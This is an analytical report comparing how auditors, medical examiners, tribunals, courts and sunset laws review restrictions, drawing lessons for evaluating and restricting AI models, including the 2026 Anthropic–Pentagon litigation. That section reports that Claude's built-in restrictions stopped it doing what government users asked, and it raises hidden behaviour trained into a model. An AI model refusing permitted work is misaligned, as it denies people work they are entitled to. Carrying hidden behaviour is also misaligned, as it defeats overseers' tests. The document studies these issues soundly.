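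Gujarat's auditors reported to a board that could cut off a plant's electricity. Norway's doctors reported to colleagues who could ignore them, and most outside evaluators of AI are in the same position. If a developer can release a system regardless of the evaluation, making the evaluator more independent may improve the report without changing the developer's decision.

Norway also ran short of examiners. The researchers dropped 918 people from the group due for an examination because the nine doctors had no time to see them.

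### Honest examiners who disagree

In insurance, an "independent medical examiner" is a doctor who judges a claimant's injury, disability or fitness for work without having treated them. The doctor is independent of the patient, but in much of the United States the insurer that may have to pay the claim can choose and pay the examiner, often through a company that keeps a list of willing doctors. A claimant might see one or two examiners in a lifetime, while an insurer sees thousands of their reports and can learn which doctors tend to find people fit for work, then send them more cases.

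The choice of examiner matters more because doctors often disagree. In *Inter-rater agreement in evaluation of disability*, Barth, de Boer and colleagues (2017) reviewed 23 studies from 12 countries in which several professionals judged the same person's capacity to work. They compared the studies by reliability, which is 1 when examiners agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The median was 0.45 in insurance settings and 0.76 in research settings. Only two of the 16 insurance studies found excellent reliability.

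Examiners in insurance cases have to apply legal rules about who deserves benefits, and those in the research studies did not, so the gap between the two settings is not due only to insurers' money. Barth and colleagues found better reliability when examiners used a standard instrument and recommended developing more such instruments.

*The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* describes two studies by Swiss researchers in which several psychiatrists judged each patient, using a structured interview and a standard rating form. Reliability was 0.43 in the first study and 0.44 in the second, which tested more intensive training. The researchers were disappointed with these results. Some of the psychiatrists watched the same video of a patient, so they had the same evidence and must have interpreted it differently.

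Examiners' ratings can also be reliable but far apart. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, a later analysis of the Swiss studies, distinguishes reliability, which is how well the ratings tell claimants apart, from agreement, which is how close the ratings are to each other. If two examiners rank ten claimants in the same order, but one always rates them 30 points more fit for work, they tell the claimants apart equally well but could award benefits to different people. A readiness verdict for an AI model needs agreement because it depends on whether the model meets a threshold.

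More consistent scores can be less accurate. Palo Alto University describes a comparison of graduate students, who scored the Psychopathy Checklist from files, with licensed clinicians, who also interviewed the offenders. The clinicians' scores varied more but were better at predicting violence. The interviews seem to have given them useful information that is hard to standardise. An AI evaluator might get similar information by talking to a developer's engineers.

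When honest examiners disagree this much, an insurer can get the answer it wants without corrupting anyone. Suppose a claimant's true capacity for work is 50%, and doctors' ratings vary around that with a standard deviation of 15 points because some doctors are habitually stricter than others. An insurer that knows the habits of five local doctors and sends the claimant to the strictest will get a rating of about 67% on average, even though all five could pass an ethics review.

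### How Texas and California changed who chooses

In Texas, the state chooses the doctor for many disputes over workplace injuries. If someone disputes how badly an injury has permanently impaired a worker, the Texas Labor Code's *Dispute as to Impairment Rating* (2024) requires the state to send the worker to the next available doctor on its list. These "designated doctors" also settle questions such as whether the worker can return to work. *Designated Doctors in the Texas Workers' Compensation System* (Garza and Hinojosa, 2026) explains that a doctor who receives a case moves to the bottom of the list. The insurer pays a fee fixed by state rules. It may not talk to the doctor about the injury before the examination, though the worker may. The Texas Administrative Code also excludes any doctor who has treated the worker for the same condition, or for anything in the past year.

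Each of these rules has an obvious counterpart in AI. A developer could pay a fixed fee without choosing the evaluator, and could have to supply its evidence without first explaining how it hopes the evaluator will read it. (The lawyer's 15 minutes in the forensic experiment suggest that this last rule is worth having.)

It is much harder to say whether the Texas doctors give better verdicts. In 2024, the state upheld 98.6% of their ratings, but that figure includes the roughly 93% that nobody disputed. In recent years, the state has upheld roughly 80% of disputed ratings. Even that is weak evidence of accuracy, because the state favors the designated doctor's findings from the start, treating them as the best information available. Garza and Hinojosa compare doctors who use scheduling companies with doctors who work alone. They do not compare either group with doctors whom insurers choose,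 so their comparison does not show what the state's list achieves.

The scheduling companies are a possible weakness. Texas had 304 designated doctors in 2024, and 209 of them used a private company to arrange appointments, handle records and send out reports. One company, ExamWorks, handled more than a quarter of all appointments and also arranges medical examinations for insurers. There is no evidence here that it influences any doctor's findings, and the state holds doctors responsible for a company's violations. But the state does not regulate these companies. Insurers no longer choose the doctor, but a business that has insurers as clients still does much of the administrative work.

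The rotating list has also caused delays. Doctors and workers rescheduled about a third of appointments, mostly because the doctor was unavailable. The Texas Department of Insurance cites a 2010 staff report which found that, under an earlier version of the system, the state often appointed several designated doctors to one claim, and that this could confuse the dispute. The legislature responded in 2011 by requiring the first doctor to stay with the claim unless the state removed them. A new examiner each time is harder for one side to influence, but someone then has to reconcile the different opinions, and each new examiner has to learn the case from the beginning. Duflo and colleagues similarly say that financial auditors need time to learn a client's books and might do better with assignments of several years.

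In California, the state draws three qualified doctors at random. If the worker has a lawyer, each side strikes one name. A worker without a lawyer picks one of the three.

Striking names can work better than choosing a doctor at random. In the example above, a random doctor's rating has a standard deviation of 15 points. If both lawyers know the doctors, one removes the strictest and the other removes the most lenient, which leaves the middle one and reduces the standard deviation to about 10 points. If only the insurer's lawyer knows them, that lawyer removes the most lenient doctor, the worker's lawyer guesses which of the other two to remove, and the average rating moves about 6 points in the insurer's favour. The method is fair only to the extent that both sides know the doctors equally well, so a state that uses it should publish each examiner's past ratings.

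### Ending a guardianship

Most of these examiners decide whether someone should get money. Guardianship cases are closer to certifying an AI system's readiness, because a medical opinion helps a judge decide whether to end a restriction on a person. A guardianship, called a conservatorship in some American states, gives someone else legal power over an adult's money, medical care or living arrangements. A judge can end it if the person has recovered the ability to make these decisions, and usually wants evidence from a doctor or psychologist.

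States differ on who finds that doctor. In Florida, anyone who thinks the person has recovered can tell the court, which then appoints a physician to examine them. The court uses a committee of three examiners to decide whether someone has lost capacity, so lifting the restriction takes less medical evidence than imposing it. In many other places, the person under guardianship has to find and pay an examiner, which is difficult for someone who does not control their own money. The guardian may oppose the request and, in many states, can ask to pay the legal costs out of the person's funds.

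The best-known example is the singer Britney Spears, whom a California court put under a conservatorship in 2008. Her father controlled her money for most of the next 13 years. In 2021 she asked the court to end the conservatorship without another evaluation, and the judge did so that November. A court therefore doesn't always need a new medical evaluation to end a guardianship, although few people under guardianship have her lawyers or her public support.

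Nobody can say with confidence how often American courts restore the rights of adults under guardianship, and many states lack a reliable count even of how many such adults there are. Lawyers and disability advocates generally describe restoration as rare. The success rate in cases that reach a judge can be misleading. If ten out of 1,000 people ask for their rights back and eight succeed, the success rate is 80%, but 99% of the people never asked. Some of them have permanent conditions and would have failed. Others may not know that they can ask, or may be unable to pay.

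A developer wants its model on the market and, unlike a person under guardianship, has the money, the lawyers and most of the evidence. A system that waits for someone to request a review will therefore work quite well for developers, but badly for anyone who wants a restriction lifted and has no means of obtaining a verdict, such as a small company that cannot get cleared for a restricted model.

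### Which findings apply to AI evaluators

The most relevant finding for AI is that rules of conduct do not make up for letting one side choose the auditor. Gujarat's auditors had to be qualified, served limited terms and could lose their certification, yet they still concealed most of the violations. A code of conduct for AI evaluators would probably be no more effective unless someone checked their work.

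METR takes no fee, so payment is less of a problem in its case. But the forensic experts became biased without a fee that depended on their answers, and developers still choose METR and control what it sees. It is also unclear which side METR would favour. The forensic experiment showed that people lean towards the side they think they are on, and someone who joined an evaluator because they worry about AI might feel more loyalty to that cause than to the developer they are working inside.

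The market for evaluating frontier AI has far fewer clients than Gujarat's audit market. The Gujarat study included 473 plants and, in its first year, 42 audit firms, so an auditor who lost one plant could look for another. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and losing access to one would seriously hurt any evaluator. Evaluators therefore face more pressure to please the companies than Gujarat's auditors did. Random assignment would also be less useful, because choosing at random among two or three evaluators who have all worked with the company before would not change much. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a concentrated market can encourage honesty, because each auditor has a more valuable reputation to protect, but they add that recent American history shows this is not enough.

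AI evaluators also lack a settled way to check whether a result is correct. The engineers in Gujarat used the same accepted methods as the auditors and compared the results with a legal limit, so a large gap between an auditor's readings and theirs meant that the auditor was probably wrong. METR's benchmark estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic varied so much with the assumptions that a much lower figure from a second team would not show that METR had exaggerated. Bias is hardest to detect in this kind of judgement, and the forensic results suggest that it is also largest there.

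An assessment of a model is easier to repeat than an assessment of a company. Two teams can test identical copies of a model, which no doctor can do with a patient. But an embedded evaluator mostly studies a company, which changes between assessments. By the time a second team arrives, engineers may have fixed the monitor that the first team criticised, and staff will have practised answering the questions.

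Developers could still use Gujarat's surprise checks for the tests in an evaluation. A second evaluator would rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, without telling the first evaluator which ones. If a report contained 50 test results and 29% were wrong, the rate of false compliance in Gujarat, rerunning ten would uncover at least one error about 97% of the time. If only 5% were wrong, the chance would be around 40%, so the method is better at catching an evaluator who is routinely careless or dishonest than one who makes an occasional mistake.

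The forensic experiment would be harder to copy, but researchers could give many evaluators the same safety file on a retired model and tell half that the developer had commissioned the review and half that a regulator had. They would need about 45 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the biggest one in the forensic study, and about 130 for a medium-sized effect. METR employs about 35 people, so the researchers would have to recruit from most of the field. They would also have to keep the deception secret even though many of the participants know each other. After deceiving participants in the forensic study, one of its researchers doubted that his profession would ever believe him again.

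## Courts and tribunals that review detention and restriction

Norway's independent doctors examined patients carefully but changed nothing, because the patients' own doctors could ignore their conclusions. Courts have dealt with the same problem for much longer, in cases about people whom a government has detained and still considers dangerous. A review can free someone only if the reviewer is independent of the restriction holder, has no duty to defer to it, can get its own evidence, and can order release. Many systems fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

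### A tribunal that could only advise

In 1968 an English court convicted a man, identified in the records as X, of wounding a workmate with a spanner. It sent him indefinitely to Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. Under the Mental Health Act 1959, the Home Secretary, a government minister, decided when a "restricted" patient like X could leave.

X left Broadmoor on conditional discharge in 1971, went home to his wife and eventually found steady work. On 5 April 1974 his wife told his probation officer that he was still deluded and threatening, and that she would leave him the next day. The Home Secretary ordered him back to Broadmoor on 5 April, without a medical examination, and he stayed there until February 1976.

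X asked a court for habeas corpus, a procedure in which whoever detains a person must justify the detention to a judge. But the 1959 Act let the Home Secretary recall any restricted patient on conditional release. Once the judges found that X was such a patient, X had to show that the recall was unlawful. He had little chance of doing so, because the Home Office had given his lawyers only a vague explanation.

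A recalled patient could also have his case sent to a Mental Health Review Tribunal, made up of a lawyer, an independent psychiatrist and a third member. The tribunal could look at the whole case, but it only advised the Home Secretary, who was free to reject the advice. The advice was confidential, and patients learned only that the Home Secretary had considered it, so they couldn't tell whether he had followed it. Outside evaluators of AI also write mostly advisory reports, but they can publish some of what they find.

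X complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which in *X v. the United Kingdom* (1981) accepted the emergency recall but found that Britain had denied him a proper review afterwards. The court reasoned as follows:

1. A mental disorder can end, and the justification for detention ends with it. A hearing at the start is therefore not enough, and the patient is entitled to further reviews at reasonable intervals.
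2. The reviewer must be able to ask whether the disorder persists and whether the minister was entitled to think that public safety still required detention. Habeas corpus was too narrow for that.
3. The reviewer need not be an ordinary court. A specialised tribunal would do if it was independent and its procedure was fair.
4. The reviewer must be able to order release, which the British tribunals could not do.

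The court did not ask reviewers to substitute their own judgement for the minister's on every point. It accepted that officials need wide discretion in an emergency, as long as the detention is short. By the same reasoning, a government could withdraw a dangerous AI model at once, provided that a reviewer with real power examined the case soon afterwards.

Parliament changed the law in 1982 and consolidated the changes in the Mental Health Act 1983. Tribunals, usually chaired by a judge, could now discharge restricted patients themselves. Patients could apply every year, and the Home Secretary had to refer a patient's case if no tribunal had heard it for three years. These changes did not make it harder to restrict someone in the first place. In an answer recorded in Hansard (1983), the Home Secretary said that the judgment had not diminished the power to impose restriction orders.

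The tribunals still had one serious weakness until 2001, because patients had to prove that the grounds for detention no longer existed. A tribunal that was unsure had to leave the patient in hospital. An English court then found this rule incompatible with the right to liberty, and the government moved the burden of proof to the detaining side.

### Guantánamo before and after Al-Adahi

In 2002 the United States began holding prisoners at its naval base in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. Panels of military officers later decided whether each man was an enemy combatant. The men had no lawyers at these hearings and could not see classified evidence.

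In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the detainees had a constitutional right to habeas corpus. A court hearing such a case had to be able to consider new evidence in the detainee's favour and to order release. The D.C. Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court in Washington, summarised this as a "meaningful opportunity" to challenge the detention and a "meaningful review" of the grounds for it.

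*No Hearing Habeas*, a study by Denbeaux, Hafetz and colleagues at Seton Hall University's law school, found that detainees won 59% of the 34 petitions decided in the two years up to July 2010. They won only one of the next 12, and the appeals court overturned that decision.

The study dates the change to the appeals court's ruling against Mohammed al-Adahi. He had travelled between Afghan cities during the American attack, supposedly on vacation, and crossed into Pakistan on a bus carrying wounded fighters. According to Quimbee's *Mohammed Al-Adahi v. Barack Obama*, the trial judge found no reliable evidence that he belonged to al-Qaida and ordered his release. The appeals court reversed this decision, mainly because the judge had considered each piece of evidence separately rather than as a whole.

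The appeals court had a point, because a judge who rejects each fact for being insufficient by itself can reach the wrong answer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a man is a member, and that each of three suspicious facts is twice as likely if he is. One fact raises the chance to 33%, which is not enough to detain him if the standard is "more likely than not". All three raise it to 67%, which is enough. But this calculation requires the facts to be independent. If all three came from one unreliable informant, they might raise the chance hardly more than one fact would, leaving it near 33%.

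In 2011 the appeals court went further in the case of Adnan Latif, the only detainee to have won since Al-Adahi. It told judges to presume that a government intelligence report accurately recorded what its source had said, unless the detainee could rebut this. A detainee at Guantánamo can rarely find the report's author. The judges remained independent and could still order release, but they now had to defer to the government on part of the evidence.

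The courts also accepted circumstantial evidence. The D.C. Circuit (2020) recounts that it had earlier approved the detention of a man named Ali. It relied on the time he had spent with a militant force's senior leaders, the English lessons he took while with them, and nearby documents and equipment associated with terrorism.

Denbeaux had represented Guantánamo detainees, and his language was not neutral: Seton Hall Law quotes him as saying that judges were "effectively robo-signing habeas denials". The numbers are small, but if Al-Adahi had made no difference, a fall this large would happen by chance only about one time in 400.

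The order of the cases is a bigger problem for the study. The government reviewed all the detainees in 2009 and was sending some home, so the men whose petitions came later may have had more evidence against them. The study also found that judges rejected fewer of the government's allegations after Al-Adahi, which could mean that judges deferred more or that the evidence was better. Since the appeals court had told judges to give the government's reports more credit, deference probably explains much of the fall, but the study can't show how much.

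### Cleared and still held

Even detainees who won in court could remain at Guantánamo. In October 2008 a judge ordered the government to release into the United States 17 Uighurs, members of a mostly Muslim minority from western China. The government no longer claimed that they were enemy combatants, but it could not send them to China, where they might face torture. The appeals court ruled in 2009 that judges had no power to let them into the United States. The last three left for Slovakia at the end of 2013.

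President Obama created a separate system of Periodic Review Boards in 2011. Officials from six parts of the government, including the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, decide whether a man's detention is still necessary to protect the country from a significant threat. All the members work for the executive branch, which also holds the detainees, so the boards are not independent. They have still approved many men for transfer.

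A detainee approved for transfer still stays at Guantánamo until the State Department finds a country that will take him, and Congress has attached its own conditions to transfers. In January 2025 the United States sent 11 Yemenis to Oman. Officials had first approved at least one of them for transfer in 2010. Fifteen men remained at Guantánamo, three of them already approved for transfer. Latif was also on the government's transfer list when he died there in 2012.

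The boards can also be slow. One detainee had a hearing in July 2021, and his board had still not posted a decision by May 2023.

In these cases the detaining authority agreed that detention was no longer necessary, but the men remained in detention because nobody had to release them by a set date. A verdict that lifts a government's restriction on an AI system would also need a deadline for the government to comply.

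### Two decades without a full discharge

Since 1994, Minnesota's sex offender programme has detained people for treatment, usually after they have finished their prison sentences. In theory they can leave when they no longer need treatment in a secure facility and no longer endanger the public. By 2015 the programme held about 700 people and had released a few provisionally, under supervision, but it had never fully discharged anyone. Wisconsin, which also began a similar programme in 1994, had fully discharged more than 100 people by 2015.

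Minnesota's procedure appears sound. A detainee petitions a board of experts, the board makes a recommendation, and three judges decide. The judges are independent of the programme, can order release and have no formal duty to agree with its staff.

The weakness was in how evidence reached the reviewers. The programme did not regularly reassess whether its detainees were still dangerous, so detainees had to start the review process themselves and wait, sometimes for years. The programme's own staff also judged detainees' progress in treatment, and very few people reached the last stage. Release became harder still in 2013, when the governor told officials to oppose further provisional releases until the legislature had reviewed the system.

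Detainees brought a class action, *Karsjens*. The federal judge, Donovan Frank, appointed four experts, who gave him evidence independent of the programme. In June 2015 he ruled the system unconstitutional, partly because the state could not say which detainees still met the legal test for detention.

An appeals court reversed his ruling in January 2017. It asked only whether the law was rationally related to protecting the public and whether the state's conduct was shocking enough to violate the Constitution. It also pointed out that detainees could petition for release. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

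The lawsuit still seems to have had some effect. In 2014 Frank's experts recommended releasing a man the state had detained for things he did as a juvenile. In August 2016 he became the first person to be fully discharged, and others have followed. The state may have felt pressure from the case, or the programme may have been running long enough for more people to complete it.

A reviewer of AI restrictions could fail in the same way if it waited for petitions and relied on the restricting authority's tests. It would need to schedule its own assessments and have staff or outside experts to carry them out.

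### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 two American courts reviewed a restriction on Anthropic's AI system, Claude, in a case that began with a disagreement about readiness. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be.

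Anthropic therefore both maintained a restriction and judged when to lift it. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, Anthropic suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that no supplier would have a veto over the military. Both positions are understandable, because the developer knows more about how its model fails, while an elected government has a better claim to decide how a country fights.

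On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from any commercial dealings with it. The department then made the designation under two laws, each of which sends challenges to a different court. Anthropic filed both of its cases on 9 March.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
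|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law on military information systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The department's evidence | A "slim" record that did not justify its actions | "Ample support" for its conclusion |
| Its motive | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Notice and a chance to respond | Inadequate | Adequate |
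| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin accepted that the government "is certainly owed deference" on national security, then compared its reasons with its records. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael had written after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

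Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and it based this on the company's hostility in the press.

The department's behaviour made even this hard to believe. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Shortly before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude under a different law, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. Government agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

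The appeals court deferred much more to the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It left the President and the Secretary to balance the risks, as *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports.

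Lin considered one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

The majority had some reason to worry. Anthropic cannot alter a model that the military already has, but it could train unwelcome behaviour into the next one before delivery, and no test can prove that a model has no hidden behaviour. However, the military tests each new Claude model before using it, and the record in California contained no explanation of why those tests would be insufficient. The same worry applies to every other developer. Anthropic was different because the department distrusted it, and a court that defers to a restriction holder about whom to trust will rarely have much left to review.

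The difference between the two rulings can't be attributed to deference alone, because they involved different laws and different judges. The government also argued that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Still, both rulings concerned the same events, and much of the disagreement was about how closely to examine the government's explanation of them.

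Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to defence contractors. The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggested that Congress had other threats in mind. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. Morse cites three major cases since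 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive, which is suggestive but weak evidence for a forecast.

### What judges can check without technical knowledge

Judges are poorly placed to decide whether a model contains a hidden flaw. Defence officials have engineers and secret intelligence, and a judge who wrongly overrules them could put soldiers at risk. The appeals court had given a similar reason in April for refusing to suspend the designation while it considered the case, saying it did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict.

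But Lin's most damaging findings required no knowledge of machine learning. She reached them by comparing the date of the memo with the dates of the announcements and by reading Michael's emails. The law also allowed a designation only if less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and the record did not show which ones the department had considered. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer offered an obvious one at the appeals court's hearing in May, which was for the government to stop buying Claude if it did not meet the government's needs.

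Courts can also check when a company learned the case against it. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that a determination dated 3 March did not reach it until 19 March, ten days after the company had sued. X's lawyers had failed for much the same reason, because the Home Office did not tell them the case against X.

Courts can test whether an agency's stated reasons are genuine. Just Security describes a case in which the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Secretary's explanation for adding a question to the census because it "seems to have been contrived". The Court held that agencies must give genuine reasons for important decisions, even when the law leaves the decision to them. The case did not involve national security, though, and judges have been less willing to question whether an official's reasons are genuine in cases that do.

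A review of procedure will catch a restriction holder who is careless or dishonest, but it can miss one who follows every step and is still wrong. An agency that loses because its memo was inadequate can often write a better one and impose the same restriction again.

When judges can't avoid the technical question, they can get help. Judge Frank appointed experts in Minnesota, and British mental health tribunals include a psychiatrist. A tribunal for AI restrictions could seat engineers beside a judge, but it would have to find engineers with no ties to the developers or the agencies.

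Time may be a harder problem than expertise. The appeals court expedited Anthropic's case and still took 200 days to decide it. If developers release new models every two months, a ruling that slow would come after about three successors to the model in question. Temporary orders are much faster. On 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, the California court suspended the designation it was reviewing. The appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, so it stayed in force throughout the case.

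### How a company or a model differs from a detained person

X's case depended on his right to liberty. European human rights law assumes that a person should be free, and the state must justify each continued period of detention. No such assumption applies to a company's product. Anthropic won in California because of its rights to free speech and fair procedure, and because the department had exceeded its legal powers. Lin also noted that the military can choose whichever AI supplier it likes, so even a complete victory would not oblige the military to use Claude.

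A mistaken restriction also does less lasting harm than a mistaken imprisonment, because a prisoner cannot get years back. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, but a company can recover from a financial loss. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, it contrasted national security with the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

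In the earlier threshold model, if a person's freedom raises the benefit of lifting a restriction from 1 to 9, equal to the harm, the threshold for lifting it falls from 90% to 50%. It is therefore reasonable to make the state prove that a person is still dangerous but make a developer prove that a very dangerous type of model is now safe. The developer should still get reasons, access to the evidence and a reviewer that can overrule the restriction holder, because none of these depends on who bears the burden of proof.

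Courts also hear mainly from those hurt by a restriction. A company that loses sales can sue the government, but someone who faces a slightly higher risk because a developer released a model too early usually can't sue until harm has occurred or is imminent. Judicial review is therefore better at ending restrictions that last too long than at preventing developers from lifting them too soon.

An AI system has no recognised right to liberty and cannot bring a case, whereas X could at least hire lawyers and put his own account before a judge. When the Pentagon excluded Claude, Anthropic was the party in court, and it argued for its own rights. If Claude's interests matter, they will not always match the company's.

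## Laws and agencies with expiry dates

A court can lift a restriction only after somebody sues, whereas a sunset clause ends it on a set date unless its supporters win a renewal. American legislators have used these clauses widely since the 1970s. They usually renew, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes a deadline will force a fresh judgement.

### How an expiry date changes the default

Suppose a bill must get through a committee, two chambers and a governor, with a 60% chance at each stage. A bill to repeal an ordinary restriction then has a 13% chance of passing, so the restriction has an 87% chance of surviving. If the restriction has an expiry date, its supporters must pass a bill to renew it, and its chance of surviving drops to 13% even though no legislator has changed their mind. An expiry date also makes it harder to avoid a debate. McNeely (1994), in *Is the sun setting on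 the Texas sunset law?*, explains that lobby groups can normally keep criticism of an agency from getting out of committee, but an agency that needs a bill to survive gives its critics an opportunity to be heard.

Legislatures have combined expiry and review in different ways:

| Design | Example | Who prepares the evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | US surveillance powers | Mostly the agencies that use them | The power ends |
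| Expiry with a separate review | Colorado's licensing boards | A state review office | The board closes after a year |
| Review without expiry | One Colorado state division, every ten years | The same review office | The division continues |

If an agency has no expiry date, a review can leave out the main question of whether the agency should continue. The Colorado Office of Policy, Research and Regulatory Reform reviewed a division that cost about $37.5 million a year and suggested improvements. It made no recommendation on whether the division should continue, because the legislature had scheduled a review but no repeal.

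### State sunset reviews

Colorado passed the first broad sunset law in 1976. Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *The Sunset Process* sets out how a review works today:

1. The review office studies the agency and reports by 15 October of the year before the expiry date.
2. The legislature's lawyers turn the recommendations into a draft bill.
3. A committee holds a public hearing. If the review office wants the agency to continue, it must show that the public needs it.
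4. The legislature passes a bill to continue the agency, for up to 15 years, or the agency gets a year to wind up its affairs.

The Colorado office that reviews state agencies must ask whether a programme is necessary to protect the public and, if so, whether it is the least restrictive option, as the office's director explains in *Colorado's Sunrise & Sunset Processes* (Tobias, 2022). The office gathers evidence and gives an opinion, and legislators decide. It is only moderately independent, since it belongs to the same department as most of the agencies it reviews.

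*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collected 505 recent reviews from 11 states and found that 21% ended in termination. Most of the terminations were in Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio the figure was about 11%, close to the 13% that McNeely gives for the whole country from 1976 to 1989.

An agency's work can continue after the agency is abolished. The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977, after which the state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and another 54 whose work it transferred or merged. In 2025 legislators ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass its sunset bill, and they moved the lottery to another department.

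If every review ended 11% of agencies, about half would still exist after six reviews, or 60 years at ten-year intervals. The surviving share may be even higher, because the weakest agencies probably go first. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises research by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, who found that the benefits came mostly from early reviews, before agencies learned how to survive them. Jones and Quandt also estimated that sunset laws raised a state's economic output per person by about 27% within ten years. That estimate is too large to believe, and it shrinks considerably when they leave out poorly matched states.

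Sunset reviews can still be useful when they close few agencies. The Texas commission reports that 80% of its recommendations since 2001 have become law, and most of those changed an agency without closing it. Reviews can also overcome determined lobbying. In 1980 Florida let its power to regulate trucking companies expire despite vigorous opposition from the industry's own association, according to a report in the Alaska Legislature's committee files.

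### Licences that survived advice to end them

Occupational licences are a closer comparison for AI restrictions, because a licensing law bars people from working until someone certifies that they are ready. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, found eight instances in 40 years of a state ending a licence requirement. Courts ended two of these requirements, and sunset reviews helped end at least two more, for funeral directors and egg inspectors in Colorado. In four of the eight cases, somebody soon tried to bring the licence back.

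Reviewers rarely recommended ending the licensing of an occupation. Thornton and Timmons found that the legislature "usually" ignored such recommendations, though they give no percentage. Hawaii's auditor recommended deregulating barbers and beauty workers at least three times, and legislators kept the licences each time. In Maryland, reviews in 1982, 1992 and 2012 recommended ending the licensing of foresters.

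Legislators take more notice of advice against creating a licence than of advice to end an existing one. The Institute for Justice's *Too Many Licenses* (2022) examined "sunrise" reviews, which assess proposals for new licences. Legislatures ultimately declined to enact 189 of the 273 licences that reviewers did not recommend. The Institute campaigns against licensing, and the case for the proposed licences may have been weaker than the case for existing ones. But we would expect a difference, because an existing licence has holders who benefit from keeping competitors out, while a proposed one has only prospective holders.

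Licences have become easier to end since then. Kukaev, Thornton and Timmons (2021), in *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States*, found 35 cases in about five years, more than half of them in Rhode Island. Most came from broad campaigns to reduce licensing. One of the 35 was Idaho's licence for "cemeterians", which the state created in 1989 and abolished in 2020 without ever issuing one.

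The Texas sunset process has a better record. It eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit in two legislative sessions. Most members of the Texas commission are legislators, so the people who recommend ending a licence can also vote to end it, which may explain some of the difference.

Legislatures can remove the review requirement itself. About 36 states have passed sunset laws, and Thornton and Timmons report that about half later repealed or suspended them, partly because reviews took so much time. West Hawaii Today reports that Hawaii removed most of its licensed professions from periodic review in 1994. Only two were still subject to review after the legislature made the licensing of respiratory therapists permanent.

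### Emergencies that the president renews

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs emergencies that a US president declares to use special legal powers, such as freezing foreign assets. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the federal watchdog group POGO, describes the Act's three original safeguards. An emergency would lapse after a year unless renewed. Congress could end one at any time without the president's signature, and it would consider doing so every six months.

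The first safeguard is weak because renewal is up to the president. The second disappeared after a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, and Congress now needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Under the third, the Act, as reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, requires each chamber only to "meet to consider a vote", with no penalty for failing to meet.

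For more than 40 years neither chamber voted on ending an emergency. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency over a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. POGO counts only one emergency that Congress has effectively ended. There were 30 in effect in February 2019 (Aftergood, 2019, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*) and 41 in June 2023, the oldest dating from 1979 (The Washington Times, 2023). Many of them support sanctions that Congress may well want to keep, so the number alone does not prove that presidents have abused the Act, but nobody had to make the case for keeping the emergencies in effect.

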